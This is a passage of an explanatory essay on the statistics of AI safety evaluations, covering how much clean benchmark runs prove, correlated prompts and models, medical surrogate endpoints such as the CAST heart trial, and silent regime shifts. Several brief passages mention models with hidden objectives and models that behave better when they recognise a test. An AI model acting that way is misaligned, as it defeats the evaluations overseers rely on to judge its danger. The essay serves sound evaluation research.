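The bound also depends on how testers define a harmful answer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, ran five safety benchmarks on 13 open models and scored every answer by each benchmark's method. For one benchmark's prompts, its own scorer rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while another benchmark's scorer rated about 12% of them unsafe. If a scorer catches only half of the harmful answers, a clean run of n prompts supports a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n.

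### What a clean run does to the odds

A developer may also want to know how far a clean run should lower the odds that a model is dangerous. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift those odds within a given budget. For a benchmark, the strongest evidence of safety is a clean run. It multiplies the odds by

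Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

where p_u is the harm rate of an unsafe model and p_s that of an acceptable one. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, Λ is 0.77. Someone who started at even odds would still give the model a 44% chance of being the unsafe kind. The evidence is so weak because even the unsafe model answers 99.9% of prompts harmlessly, against 99.95% for the acceptable one.

More common harms are much easier to rule out. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 clean prompts are enough to meet the 95% standard, as in the earlier example of a hidden objective that shows in 1% of tests. Kaur calculates how many clean prompts various conclusions need, assuming in the rows about odds that an acceptable model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one:

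| Conclusion | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of danger halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Unsafe model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds cut tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds cut a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far a developer needs to lower the odds that a model is unsafe depends on how much worse it considers releasing an unsafe model than delaying a safe one. If it starts from even odds and considers the release a hundred times as bad, it needs to cut the odds a hundredfold. If it considers the release a thousand times as bad, it needs about 1,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 13,800 at 0.1%.

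For sufficiently rare harms, no affordable benchmark is large enough. Let N be the largest feasible number of independent prompts, τ the value that Λ has to reach, and r the ratio p_s/p_u. A clean run can reach τ only if the unsafe rate is above approximately

p_min = −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

If a developer runs 100,000 prompts, the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one, and the test only has to halve the odds, then p_min is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 72,000. A model with that rate would give about 14 harmful answers to a million such requests. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is this rare, since nobody has good estimates for the most catastrophic ones. The figure of 100,000 is also an assumption. A developer that could run ten million independent prompts would lower p_min a hundredfold, but it is hard to write that many independent prompts about one kind of harm.

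These calculations compare rates, so they can give odd results when the question is whether a model can do something at all. An unsafe model with a harm rate of 1% should produce about five harmful answers in 520. If testers see only one, the formula cuts the odds that the model is unsafe almost sevenfold. That makes sense for rude or biased answers, where a lower rate is an improvement. But if the one harmful answer is a working design for a weapon, it proves that the model has the capability.

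### Why discrimination matters more than volume

The formula also covers testers who adapt their approach as they go. Let q₁ be the chance that a procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it appears to elicit harm from an acceptable one. An attempt that finds no harm multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Detectors for rare events in running systems depend on the same two rates.

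How much an expert team's failure proves depends on its success rates against both unsafe and acceptable models, but developers often report only the rate for unsafe ones. Kaur illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. If a team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failure cuts the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that if the harm rate were 0.001 for unsafe models and 0.0005 for acceptable ones. If a second team would also succeed against 90% of unsafe models but against 85% of acceptable ones, even five independent failures would cut the odds less than eightfold, compared with 59,049-fold for the first team.

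This changes what testers should spend money on. Adding prompts to a weak test increases the evidence only in proportion to their number. Giving testers more time, better tools or a version of the model without refusal training may raise q₁, and each failed attempt to break the model then proves more. But an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each chosen in light of the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial requires a fresh start, with another expert or at least no memory of the first attempt.

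To estimate q₁, testers need to measure how often their procedure finds the dangerous ability in a *positive control*, a model known to have it. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the result. The estimate is also uncertain, since 20 successes in 20 trials give a 95% lower bound of only 86%. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on analytical work, gives this bound for its own perfect score. If q₁ is 86%, failing to find the ability in a new model cuts the odds that the model has it by a factor of about seven, or less if the procedure sometimes raises false alarms. The failure is even weaker evidence if the new model recognises the test and the control did not.

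### When the prompts resemble one another

All of these calculations assume independent trials. Benchmark writers often produce prompts from templates or by rewording a smaller set, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ
effective sample size = n / design effect

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within it. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is about 153. The rule of three then gives a bound near 2% instead of 0.57%. This is an approximation, and for the final figure Kaur recommends a model that represents the groups directly.

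Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on real tests of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled once he accounted for questions that shared a passage. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, with only three or four questions per passage, the correction increased the standard error by 10%. The number of questions alone therefore does not show how much evidence a test provides.

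Asking the same question repeatedly causes similar confusion. In 2023 Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. If each prompt counts as one trial, the 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and Kaur notes that readers cannot work out the harm rate per response. Users face this per-response rate, which could be much lower because only about half of the responses to one of the four prompts went wrong.

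Independent prompts may still be unrepresentative. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The rule of three applies to the wider population, and only if the benchmark is a fair sample of it. Kaur found that prompts in two popular safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Most of those conversations were ordinary, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble attackers' requests.

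More prompts cannot make up for a lack of variety elsewhere in the test. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined tests in which models carry out long tasks with tools. The software that connects a model to its tools, called a *scaffold*, affects some models more than others. The reliability of a ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

V_model / [V_model + V_task/n_tasks + V_scaffold/n_scaffolds + V_rest/(n_tasks × n_scaffolds)]

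V_model is the variance due to lasting differences between models. V_task and V_scaffold measure how much those differences change from one task or scaffold to another, and V_rest is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by n_tasks. The nine benchmarks in the main dataset used two or three scaffolds each, and even infinitely many similar tasks would have improved reliability by at most 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks across all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

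### When the sample consists of models

Applying a metric to a new model requires knowing how closely the metric follows its target from one model to the next. Each past model gives one observation of this relationship: its score and its outcome. Ten models therefore give ten observations, whether each answered fifty prompts or fifty thousand. More prompts make each score more precise, but they do not show how far an eleventh model might depart from the pattern.

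Suppose the correlation between metric and target across ten models is r = 0.9. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a way to put an interval around such a figure by converting it to a quantity with a roughly normal distribution:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.9, Fisher's z is 1.47. With ten models the standard error is 1/√7, or 0.38, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.73 to 2.21. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.98. The typical error of the metric's predictions is about one fifth of the target's overall spread at 0.98, but nearly four fifths at 0.62, which is little better than guessing the average. If an analyst mistakenly counted 520 prompts for each of the ten models as 5,200 observations, the interval would shrink to between 0.895 and 0.905.

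A correlation across a mixed group of models may not hold among the strongest of them, because it can come mostly from the gap between weak and strong models. *OmniVCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about figures from cell biology and found a positive correlation between their multiple-choice accuracy and ratings of their open-ended answers, but it claims this only for the mixed pool of models tested. This limit matters to a developer deciding about a frontier model, because the metric then has to distinguish between strong models. An evaluator who checks the correlation among strong models alone may have very few left. With four models, even a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to above 0.99.

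Studies can also inflate their sample size by testing the same models under several conditions. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found a correlation of 0.84 between general knowledge and cultural sensitivity across the hundred combinations. The correlation fell to 0.23 after the average differences between models and between languages were removed, so most of it came from the averages of only ten models and ten languages.

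Small panels can also miss real relations. *IatroBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, tested whether models with more intensive safety training withheld more help from laypeople than from doctors. The analysis covered only five models, so the rank correlation had to exceed 0.90 to be significant. The observed correlation was 0.10, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.85, so a strong relation in either direction is still possible. Yet according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review by Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

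### Models from the same family

Fisher's formula assumes that the models are independent. If the ten models were five pairs of near-copies, n would be 5, and the interval around a correlation of 0.9 would run from 0.09 to 0.99. Many collections contain related models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested 13 models, nine of which were altered versions of existing models, and called one of their comparisons only suggestive because the sample was so small.

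Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models overlap when they act as judges. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The design effect gives

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

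Kohli studied errors on language questions, so these figures do not carry over directly to safety metrics. The main risk for a metric is that models depart from the usual relation between score and target in the same direction. If two models from one company share training data that contains a benchmark's answers, for example, both scores will overstate their ability. If both models are also in the metric's validation sample, the shared error looks like confirmation. Equally capable models do not cause this problem if their departures from the usual relation are unrelated.

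There is good evidence that related models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in a sample of 349 models, those from the same company or with the same basic architecture more often chose the same wrong answer. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so each new frontier model may add less independent evidence than earlier ones did. But company names are only a rough guide to which models will behave alike. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared models' answers to open-ended prompts and found that the closest match was a related model for 56 of 93 models, compared with about 43 expected by chance. Kohli's judges overlapped heavily even though they came from seven families.

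Evaluators can test the independence assumption by leaving out one company's models, fitting the relation between score and target to the rest, and checking how well it predicts the target for the omitted models. If the errors are much larger than when they leave out single models at random, similarities among models from the same company have been making the metric look better than it is. Linguists have a similar difficulty because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a *hierarchical model*, which gives each language one component shared with its family and another of its own. In one example, researchers used this model to find a correlation between two grammatical features across families, but could not determine whether it also held within them.

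Such models still need enough families. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard corrections. It warns that with 11 to 20 models, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. There are far fewer than 50 independent families of frontier models, so evaluators will have to accept wide intervals or find other evidence. *CellChain* (2026), a biology benchmark with a fixed panel of 18 models, states that its intervals do not cover uncertainty about other model families or future models.

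## What medicine learned from surrogate endpoints

Medicine has the most developed rules for using a correlated measurement, called a *surrogate endpoint*, in place of the outcome that matters. A trial of a blood pressure drug may have to follow thousands of people for years before enough of them have heart attacks to show a difference, while their blood pressure changes within weeks. *A Perspective on Biomarkers, Candidates for Surrogate End Points* describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grades these measurements. *Candidate* surrogates are still under study. *Reasonably likely* surrogates have a strong mechanistic or epidemiological argument but too little clinical evidence. *Validated* surrogates have a clear mechanistic rationale and robust clinical data showing that an effect on the surrogate predicts a particular benefit to patients. The best-known reason for wanting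 those data is a heart trial that its organisers stopped early in 1989.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and many survivors then have extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. In the 1980s doctors knew that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Their explanation, retold in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, was that extra beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that stops the heart from pumping. Drugs meant to prevent these deaths won approval because they reduced irregular beats, according to Hsiao and Parast (2026) in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*.

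Nobody had shown that suppressing the beats saved lives. The American National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began in 1982 with a pilot study, which Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes. It compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients and was too small to show any effect on deaths. With about 100 patients in each group, even the death rates the main trial later found would have meant roughly eight deaths on a drug and three on placebo, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

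The main trial, CAST for short, tested encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Its patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and still had at least six extra beats an hour, as *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* notes. They first took the drugs openly, to find one that suppressed the extra beats by 80% to 90%, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Of 2,309 recruits, 1,727 responded, and the investigators assigned them at random to the active drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already shown the improvement in the surrogate that doctors wanted. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

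| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from irregular rhythm, plus cardiac arrests that patients survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The investigators stopped testing both drugs and continued with moricizine alone. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Hsiao and Parast write that thousands of people had died because of the mistake by the time anyone discovered it.

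### Why ordinary records could not show the harm

Records of untreated survivors showed that extra beats were correlated with death, but not what would happen if a drug removed the beats. Records of treated patients did not allow a fair comparison, because doctors might have given the drugs mainly to their sickest patients, in which case extra deaths would have looked like the result of the disease. Patients who responded well to a drug might have had stronger hearts to begin with, which would have made the drug look better than it was. Nobody could tell from the records how far these biases cancelled out.

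*Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) found that 3.9% of CAST's placebo patients died within a year, a lower rate than in previous studies of heart attack survivors. Comparing CAST's treated patients with patients in those older studies, instead of with the placebo group, would have led researchers to underestimate the treatment's harm and might have led them to miss it entirely.

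A single doctor was even less likely to notice the harm. Among 30 such patients treated for ten months, CAST's rates imply about two deaths instead of one, and the doctor already knew these patients might die. There were no milder warning signs either, since the investigators found that fainting, sustained rapid rhythms and other non-fatal events were equally common in both groups. They detected the harm only by assigning the drugs at random and counting deaths.

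The proposed mechanism was plausible, and fibrillation does kill people, but the mechanism covered only how extra beats might lead to death and left out the drugs' other effects on a damaged heart. In 1991 the investigators still did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths, but they did not need to know this to stop using them. In the philosophical dispute over mechanisms, Jeremy Howick uses the case to argue that doctors should prefer statistical evidence, while Bennett Holman objects that drug companies' financial interests had distorted the research. Holman may be right that the case is a poor test of mechanistic reasoning at its best, but it still shows that a prediction can be fatally wrong even when a plausible mechanism and a real correlation both support it.

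### Prentice's criteria

In April 1989, four months before the first CAST results appeared, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a test for an effect of treatment on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. His two operational criteria are then, in simplified form:

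- P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y): the surrogate carries information about the outcome.
- P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S): for patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

Prentice stated them for death rates that change over time, but the reasoning is the same. If the treatment makes no further difference, then

P(Y | Z) = Σ P(Y | S = s) × P(S = s | Z)

where the sum runs over the possible values of the surrogate. The treatment now appears only in the last term, so it can change the outcome only by changing the surrogate. For a surrogate with two values, good and bad, the change in the death rate equals the change in the share of patients with a bad value, multiplied by the difference in death rates between bad and good. A treatment that improves the surrogate must then reduce deaths. With more than two values, Prentice also had to assume that the treatment's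 effects at different values do not cancel out.

A correlation shows only that a surrogate carries information about the outcome. A valid surrogate must also have the same relation to the outcome in treated and untreated patients, and the results of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) are incompatible with that criterion. The drugs suppressed premature heartbeats but increased deaths. If patients on the drugs and on placebo had followed the same relation between premature beats and death, with more beats meaning more risk, the drugs would have reduced deaths.

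Prentice stressed that a measurement is a surrogate only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might serve for comparing two blood pressure drugs, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol, which can prevent heart disease by another route. Data on both the surrogate and the outcome can show that the criteria are violated, but he thought that "biological or mechanistic considerations would typically also be necessary" to argue that they hold. He was pessimistic about how often they would. In one large American trial, the intervention group had clearly better blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits than the comparison group, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear.

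The criteria also describe groups, not individual patients. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) constructs a case in which Prentice's independence condition is satisfied but the paradox still occurs for individuals.

### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians speak of the *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. A small invented trial shows that the arithmetic is quite ordinary. Suppose 2,000 heart attack survivors take part, half of them on a drug:

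| | Few extra beats | Many extra beats | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 4 of 200 die (2%) | 48 of 800 die (6%) | 52 of 1,000 die (5.2%) |
| With the drug | 48 of 800 die (6%) | 20 of 200 die (10%) | 68 of 1,000 die (6.8%) |

The drug raises the share of patients with few extra beats from 20% to 80%. An analyst who knew only the death rates without the drug would expect 800 × 2% + 200 × 6%, or 28 deaths, instead of 52. But the drug also adds four percentage points to everyone's risk by some other route. The change in the death rate is therefore

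(−0.6 × 4 points) + 4 points = +1.6 points

If the direct harm had been below 2.4 points, the drug would have saved lives on balance.

Patients with few extra beats die less often than those with many, both with and without the drug. The pattern also holds if all 2,000 patients are pooled regardless of treatment, with 5.2% of those with few extra beats dying, against 6.8% of those with many. Checking whether the surrogate still predicts death would therefore not reveal the problem.

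The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging the danger in advance, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists:

- Might the treatment harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as in the example?
- Might the surrogate and the outcome have a common cause? Scarring could produce both extra beats and sudden death, and a drug that stops the beats would leave the scar as it was.
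- Might the treatment improve the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? A drug could calm the beats of patients in little danger while slightly worsening them in patients for whom they are deadly. The average would improve and more people would die.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the surrogate and the outcome can still share a common cause when the treatment is randomised, because the surrogate itself is not randomised. Answering "probably not" to all three questions requires knowledge of the disease and the drug, and CAST shows how easily experts can overestimate that knowledge.

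### Validation across trials

Another approach relies less on such judgements. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, used many trials that had measured both the surrogate and the outcome. The method has two stages, which slides from EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, summarise. For patient j in trial i, the analyst first estimates the treatment's effect on each measurement:

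S_ij = a_i + α_i Z_ij + error
Y_ij = b_i + β_i Z_ij + error

Each trial now supplies one pair of numbers, its effect on the surrogate (α_i) and its effect on the outcome (β_i). The analyst then fits a line through these pairs:

β_i = γ₀ + γ₁ α_i + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that the line accounts for. If it is close to 1, researchers can predict a new treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate alone.

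The correlation between treatment effects across trials can be very different from the correlation between patients' outcomes. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. If pathologists find no invasive cancer left after treatment, doctors call this a complete response. Across 12 trials, patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of later relapse or death of those without one (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet the trial-level R² was 0.03, so a treatment's effect on the rate of complete response barely predicted its effect on relapses and deaths. Patients with milder disease may be more likely both to have a complete response and to avoid relapse. Doctors may also treat patients without a complete response more aggressively afterwards, which narrows the gap between treatments.

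A German institute that assesses treatments sets numerical standards for this kind of evidence, which *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* reports. It considers a surrogate highly reliable if the lower end of the 95% interval for the correlation R is at least 0.85, and invalid if the upper end is at most 0.70. Applying this to four results that Buyse and colleagues cite gives:

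| Surrogate and outcome | Trials (patients) | R² with 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response, for relapse or death in breast cancer | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) | Invalid |
| Time without relapse, for survival in HER2-positive breast cancer | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) | Uncertain |
| Time without progression, for survival in advanced colorectal cancer, earlier trials | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) | Highly reliable |
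| The same, later trials | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) | Uncertain |

The HER2 result falls just short of the top grade because its R² of 0.67 corresponds to an R of 0.82. More than 21,000 patients provided only 11 treatment comparisons for the fitted line, much as thousands of prompts provide only one observation per AI model. Buyse and colleagues still consider time without relapse a reasonable main endpoint for similar trials. About 20% of these patients relapse or die within six years, while it takes about 13 years for 20% to die, so using the surrogate could halve the wait for results.

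This kind of trust does not require a mechanism. Buyse and colleagues note that a high trial-level correlation is useful for prediction even though it does not prove that the surrogate lies on the causal path. The correlation is strong evidence because it covers many interventions. If several had caused serious harm by other routes, their results would have fallen far from the regression line. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely used framework that ranks trial-level evidence highest, correlation between patients below it, and biological plausibility lowest. By that ranking, the drugs in CAST had only the two weaker kinds of support.

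For an AI metric, the model corresponds to the patient, and a change that developers make, such as a new training method or safeguard, corresponds to the treatment. Even if models that refuse more harmful test requests also cause less harm in use, training a model to refuse more of those requests may not reduce harm by the amount the correlation suggests. To find out, researchers would have to compare models with and without each of many such changes and measure the effects on both refusals and harm. They could then fit a line relating the two effects and check it on a kind of change they had left out.

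### When a new treatment differs from the old ones

A line fitted to older drugs may fail for a drug that works differently, because the new drug can affect the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate. The German standards therefore recommend validating surrogates separately for each class of drug and each stage of treatment. Statisticians have also developed models that let the relation vary between classes, as in *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships*. But a class with no completed trials contributes no data to these models.

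The relation can also weaken when the conditions in which a drug is used change. In the earlier colorectal trials, patients whose cancer progressed had few further options, so those who went longer without progression usually lived longer. Buyse and colleagues suggest that as more effective later treatments became available, survival depended more on what happened after progression. R² fell from 0.98 to 0.46, although the definition of the measurement had not changed.

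Hsiao and Parast try to estimate the risk of the surrogate paradox in a new study directly. They argue that completed studies don't need such an estimate, because researchers measured the outcome and already know whether the paradox occurred. They assume that the curve linking surrogate to outcome varies randomly from study to study. They estimate that variation from past studies, simulate several hundred possible outcomes for the new one, and count how often the treatment does harm.

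A test of this method used data from a schizophrenia trial, treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study. For one psychiatrist, whose patients had improved on the surrogate but done worse on the main scale, the estimated probability of harm was 0.15. For another, whose patients had improved on both, it was 0.02. The estimates were in the right order, but their standard errors were 0.345 and 0.308, so the method did not reliably tell the two apart. The method also assumes that the new study's curve comes from the same family as the old ones, which may not be true for a new kind of drug.

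The same caution applies to evidence of harm. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended CAST's result to heart conditions that the trial did not cover. The trial's first report had left open whether the result applied to other patients.

### How often later trials confirmed the drugs

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant *accelerated approval* to drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug, shows the value of this arrangement. It reached patients early because of its effect on blood counts and later proved to prolong their lives.

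Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. By November 2024, trials had shown longer survival for 27 of them and no survival benefit for 30. The effect of the other 33 on survival was unknown, so the share that prolongs life is between 30% and 67%. The FDA had nevertheless converted 51 of the 90 to regular approval, only 25 of them with evidence of longer survival and the other 26 on surrogates again. Sixteen uses had left the market.

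Other audits give similar figures. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found a significant effect on survival in 34 of 102 confirmatory trials, and on quality of life in 14 of the 35 that reported it. A drug can therefore help patients without prolonging their lives, and a trial can be too small to detect a real benefit. But some drugs did harm. The FDA approved olaparib for certain ovarian cancers in 2014 because tumours shrank in a study of 137 patients with no comparison group. *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review* reports that the drug had a negative effect on survival in a later randomised trial, and the company withdrew it for that use.

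Accelerated approval may have been the right policy despite these figures. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave older Americans about 76,000 extra years of life, more than two thirds of them from just three approvals. For a patient with no good alternative, a small chance of a large benefit may be worth the risk of a useless drug. The audits also cover only drugs approved on the basis of a surrogate, so they miss any drug that would have prolonged life without improving the surrogate.

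Regulators have come to rely more on surrogates. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports on a study of 385 cancer drug approvals. Between 2006–2010 and 2021–2025, the share based mainly on survival fell from 40% to 18.7%, while the share based on tumour shrinkage, which correlates only weakly with survival, rose from 10% to 42.6%. Most of the recent approvals based on surrogates were regular approvals, which do not require a confirmatory trial. Without such trials, nobody can build the record of effects on both the surrogate and survival needed to show which surrogates can be trusted.

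## Regime shifts and why some give no warning

When better treatments arrived for colorectal cancer that had progressed, doctors still measured time without progression in the same way, but it became much less useful for predicting survival. This is a *regime shift*. Researchers could detect it because they also recorded when patients died. A company that has test scores for its models, but no record of the harm that followed, can miss a similar shift.

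### What changes in a regime shift

Write M for the metric and R for the target, here the danger a model poses. A track record gives evidence about their joint distribution, P(M, R), the probability of each combination of score and danger. It has two factors:

P(M, R) = P(M) × P(R | M)

P(M) describes how often each score occurs. P(R | M) describes how dangerous models with a given score are, and people who use the metric rely on this relation. A regime shift is a change of conditions that alters P(R | M) enough to affect the decision. If P(M) stays the same during the shift, the scores give no warning, because they look just as they did before. P(M) can also change without a regime shift, as when a company's models start to score higher and are as dangerous as the old relation predicts.

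Several kinds of change can alter the relation, and different people are in a position to notice them:

| What changes | Example | Who could notice without measuring the danger |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Users write in languages that the testers hardly covered | Anyone with access to the usage logs |
| The relation itself | Laboratory equipment gets cheaper, so the same advice takes an attacker further | People who follow developments outside the company |
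| How developers make the system | Reinforcement learning supplies abilities that used to come from pretraining | The developer |
| How the measured party responds | A model behaves better when it recognises a test | Possibly nobody |

A change in inputs can raise the danger even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of requests in English and to 2% of those in a language that the benchmark leaves out. If that language's share of real requests grows from 1% to 50%, the overall rate of harmful answers rises from about 0.12% to 1.05%, but the benchmark score does not change. Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each outcome for a given input stays the same. This is the easiest change to detect, because the company can compare its usage logs with its test prompts without knowing which answers did harm.

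The other changes all affect what happens for a given input, so they look alike in the formula, but they call for different precautions. A developer knows when it has changed its training method and can treat that change as a warning, regardless of the scores. It gets no such notice when laboratory equipment becomes cheaper. The measured party's response can change because of pressure to score well or because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

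### A silent break in numbers

Suppose that a model's test score and its danger both depend on its general ability, g, and that each also has an independent error:

M = g + e
R = g + e′

All three quantities on the right are normally distributed with mean zero. The variance of g is 1, and the variance of each error is 0.05. M and R then each have a variance of 1.05, and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 1/1.05, or about 0.95, which would be excellent for a safety metric.

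A company considers any value of R above 1.5 unacceptable, and its new model scores M = 0. Under the old relation, the danger of such a model has

mean = M/1.05 = 0
variance = 1.05 − 1/1.05 ≈ 0.098

The standard deviation is about 0.31, so 1.5 is 4.8 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that the model exceeds 1.5 is about 8 in 10 million.

Now suppose the company had switched to a training method that adds 2 to R and nothing to M, perhaps because the method makes models better at carrying out long plans and the test consists of short questions. For a model that scores 0, the danger now has a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation as before. The limit of 1.5 is 1.6 standard deviations *below* the mean, so the chance of exceeding it is about 95%.

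The company can't discover this from M. The average score, the spread and the extremes are all the same as before, however many models it tests. The correlation between M and R doesn't reveal the change either if the company calculates it only for models trained in the new way. Adding a constant to one variable leaves a correlation unchanged, so it would still be 0.95 even though the old cut-off had become useless. But a single direct measurement of R would be almost conclusive, because a model with M = 0 and R = 2 is more than six standard deviations from what the old relation predicts.

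The danger goes unnoticed only when the new method raises it without raising the metric. If the method had added 2 to g, scores and danger would have risen together, and the old relation would still have been nearly right. If it had added 2 to M alone, the company would have had a false alarm.

A partial bypass can also go undetected. If the new method also raised the average score by 0.2, the company would need scores from about 200 new models to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, and frontier developers do not have that many to test. The example shows only that a silent break is possible. People who trust broad test scores implicitly assume that most new training methods improve many abilities at once, in which case most of them will also move the score.

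### Whether outcomes arrive in time

A break stays hidden only if people also observe the target late, rarely or never. Suppose the company in the example measured R directly in one new model out of ten, chosen at random. It would release an average of nine dangerous models before it discovered the break. If it measured R in every model before release, it would discover the break at once, but it would then hardly need M.

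Google Flu Trends used people's internet searches to estimate what share of doctor visits were for flu-like illness. Its errors came to light because the CDC, the American health agency, later published official figures. According to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), the journal *Nature* reported in February 2013 that Google's estimates were more than double the CDC's, although Google had built the system to predict the CDC's figures. Without the official figures for comparison, the high estimates could have been mistaken for a bad flu season.

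The remedy did not require anyone to understand why people's searches had stopped matching their illnesses. Lazer and colleagues argue that with regular recalibration, the system "could have largely healed itself". A steady supply of outcome data can largely replace a mechanistic account if the errors made in the meantime are tolerable, as doubling a flu estimate for some weeks is. Anthropic has no equivalent of the CDC's figures for checking its judgements about novel biological weapons, and the first outcome it observes might be an attack.

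In Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. The chicken's metric is the man's arrival, which has always meant food, and on the last morning he arrives as usual. After 300 feedings, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 1% on the daily risk of being killed. But the rule assumes that each day is an independent draw from the same process, and the man is waiting for the chicken to grow, so each feeding brings the killing closer.

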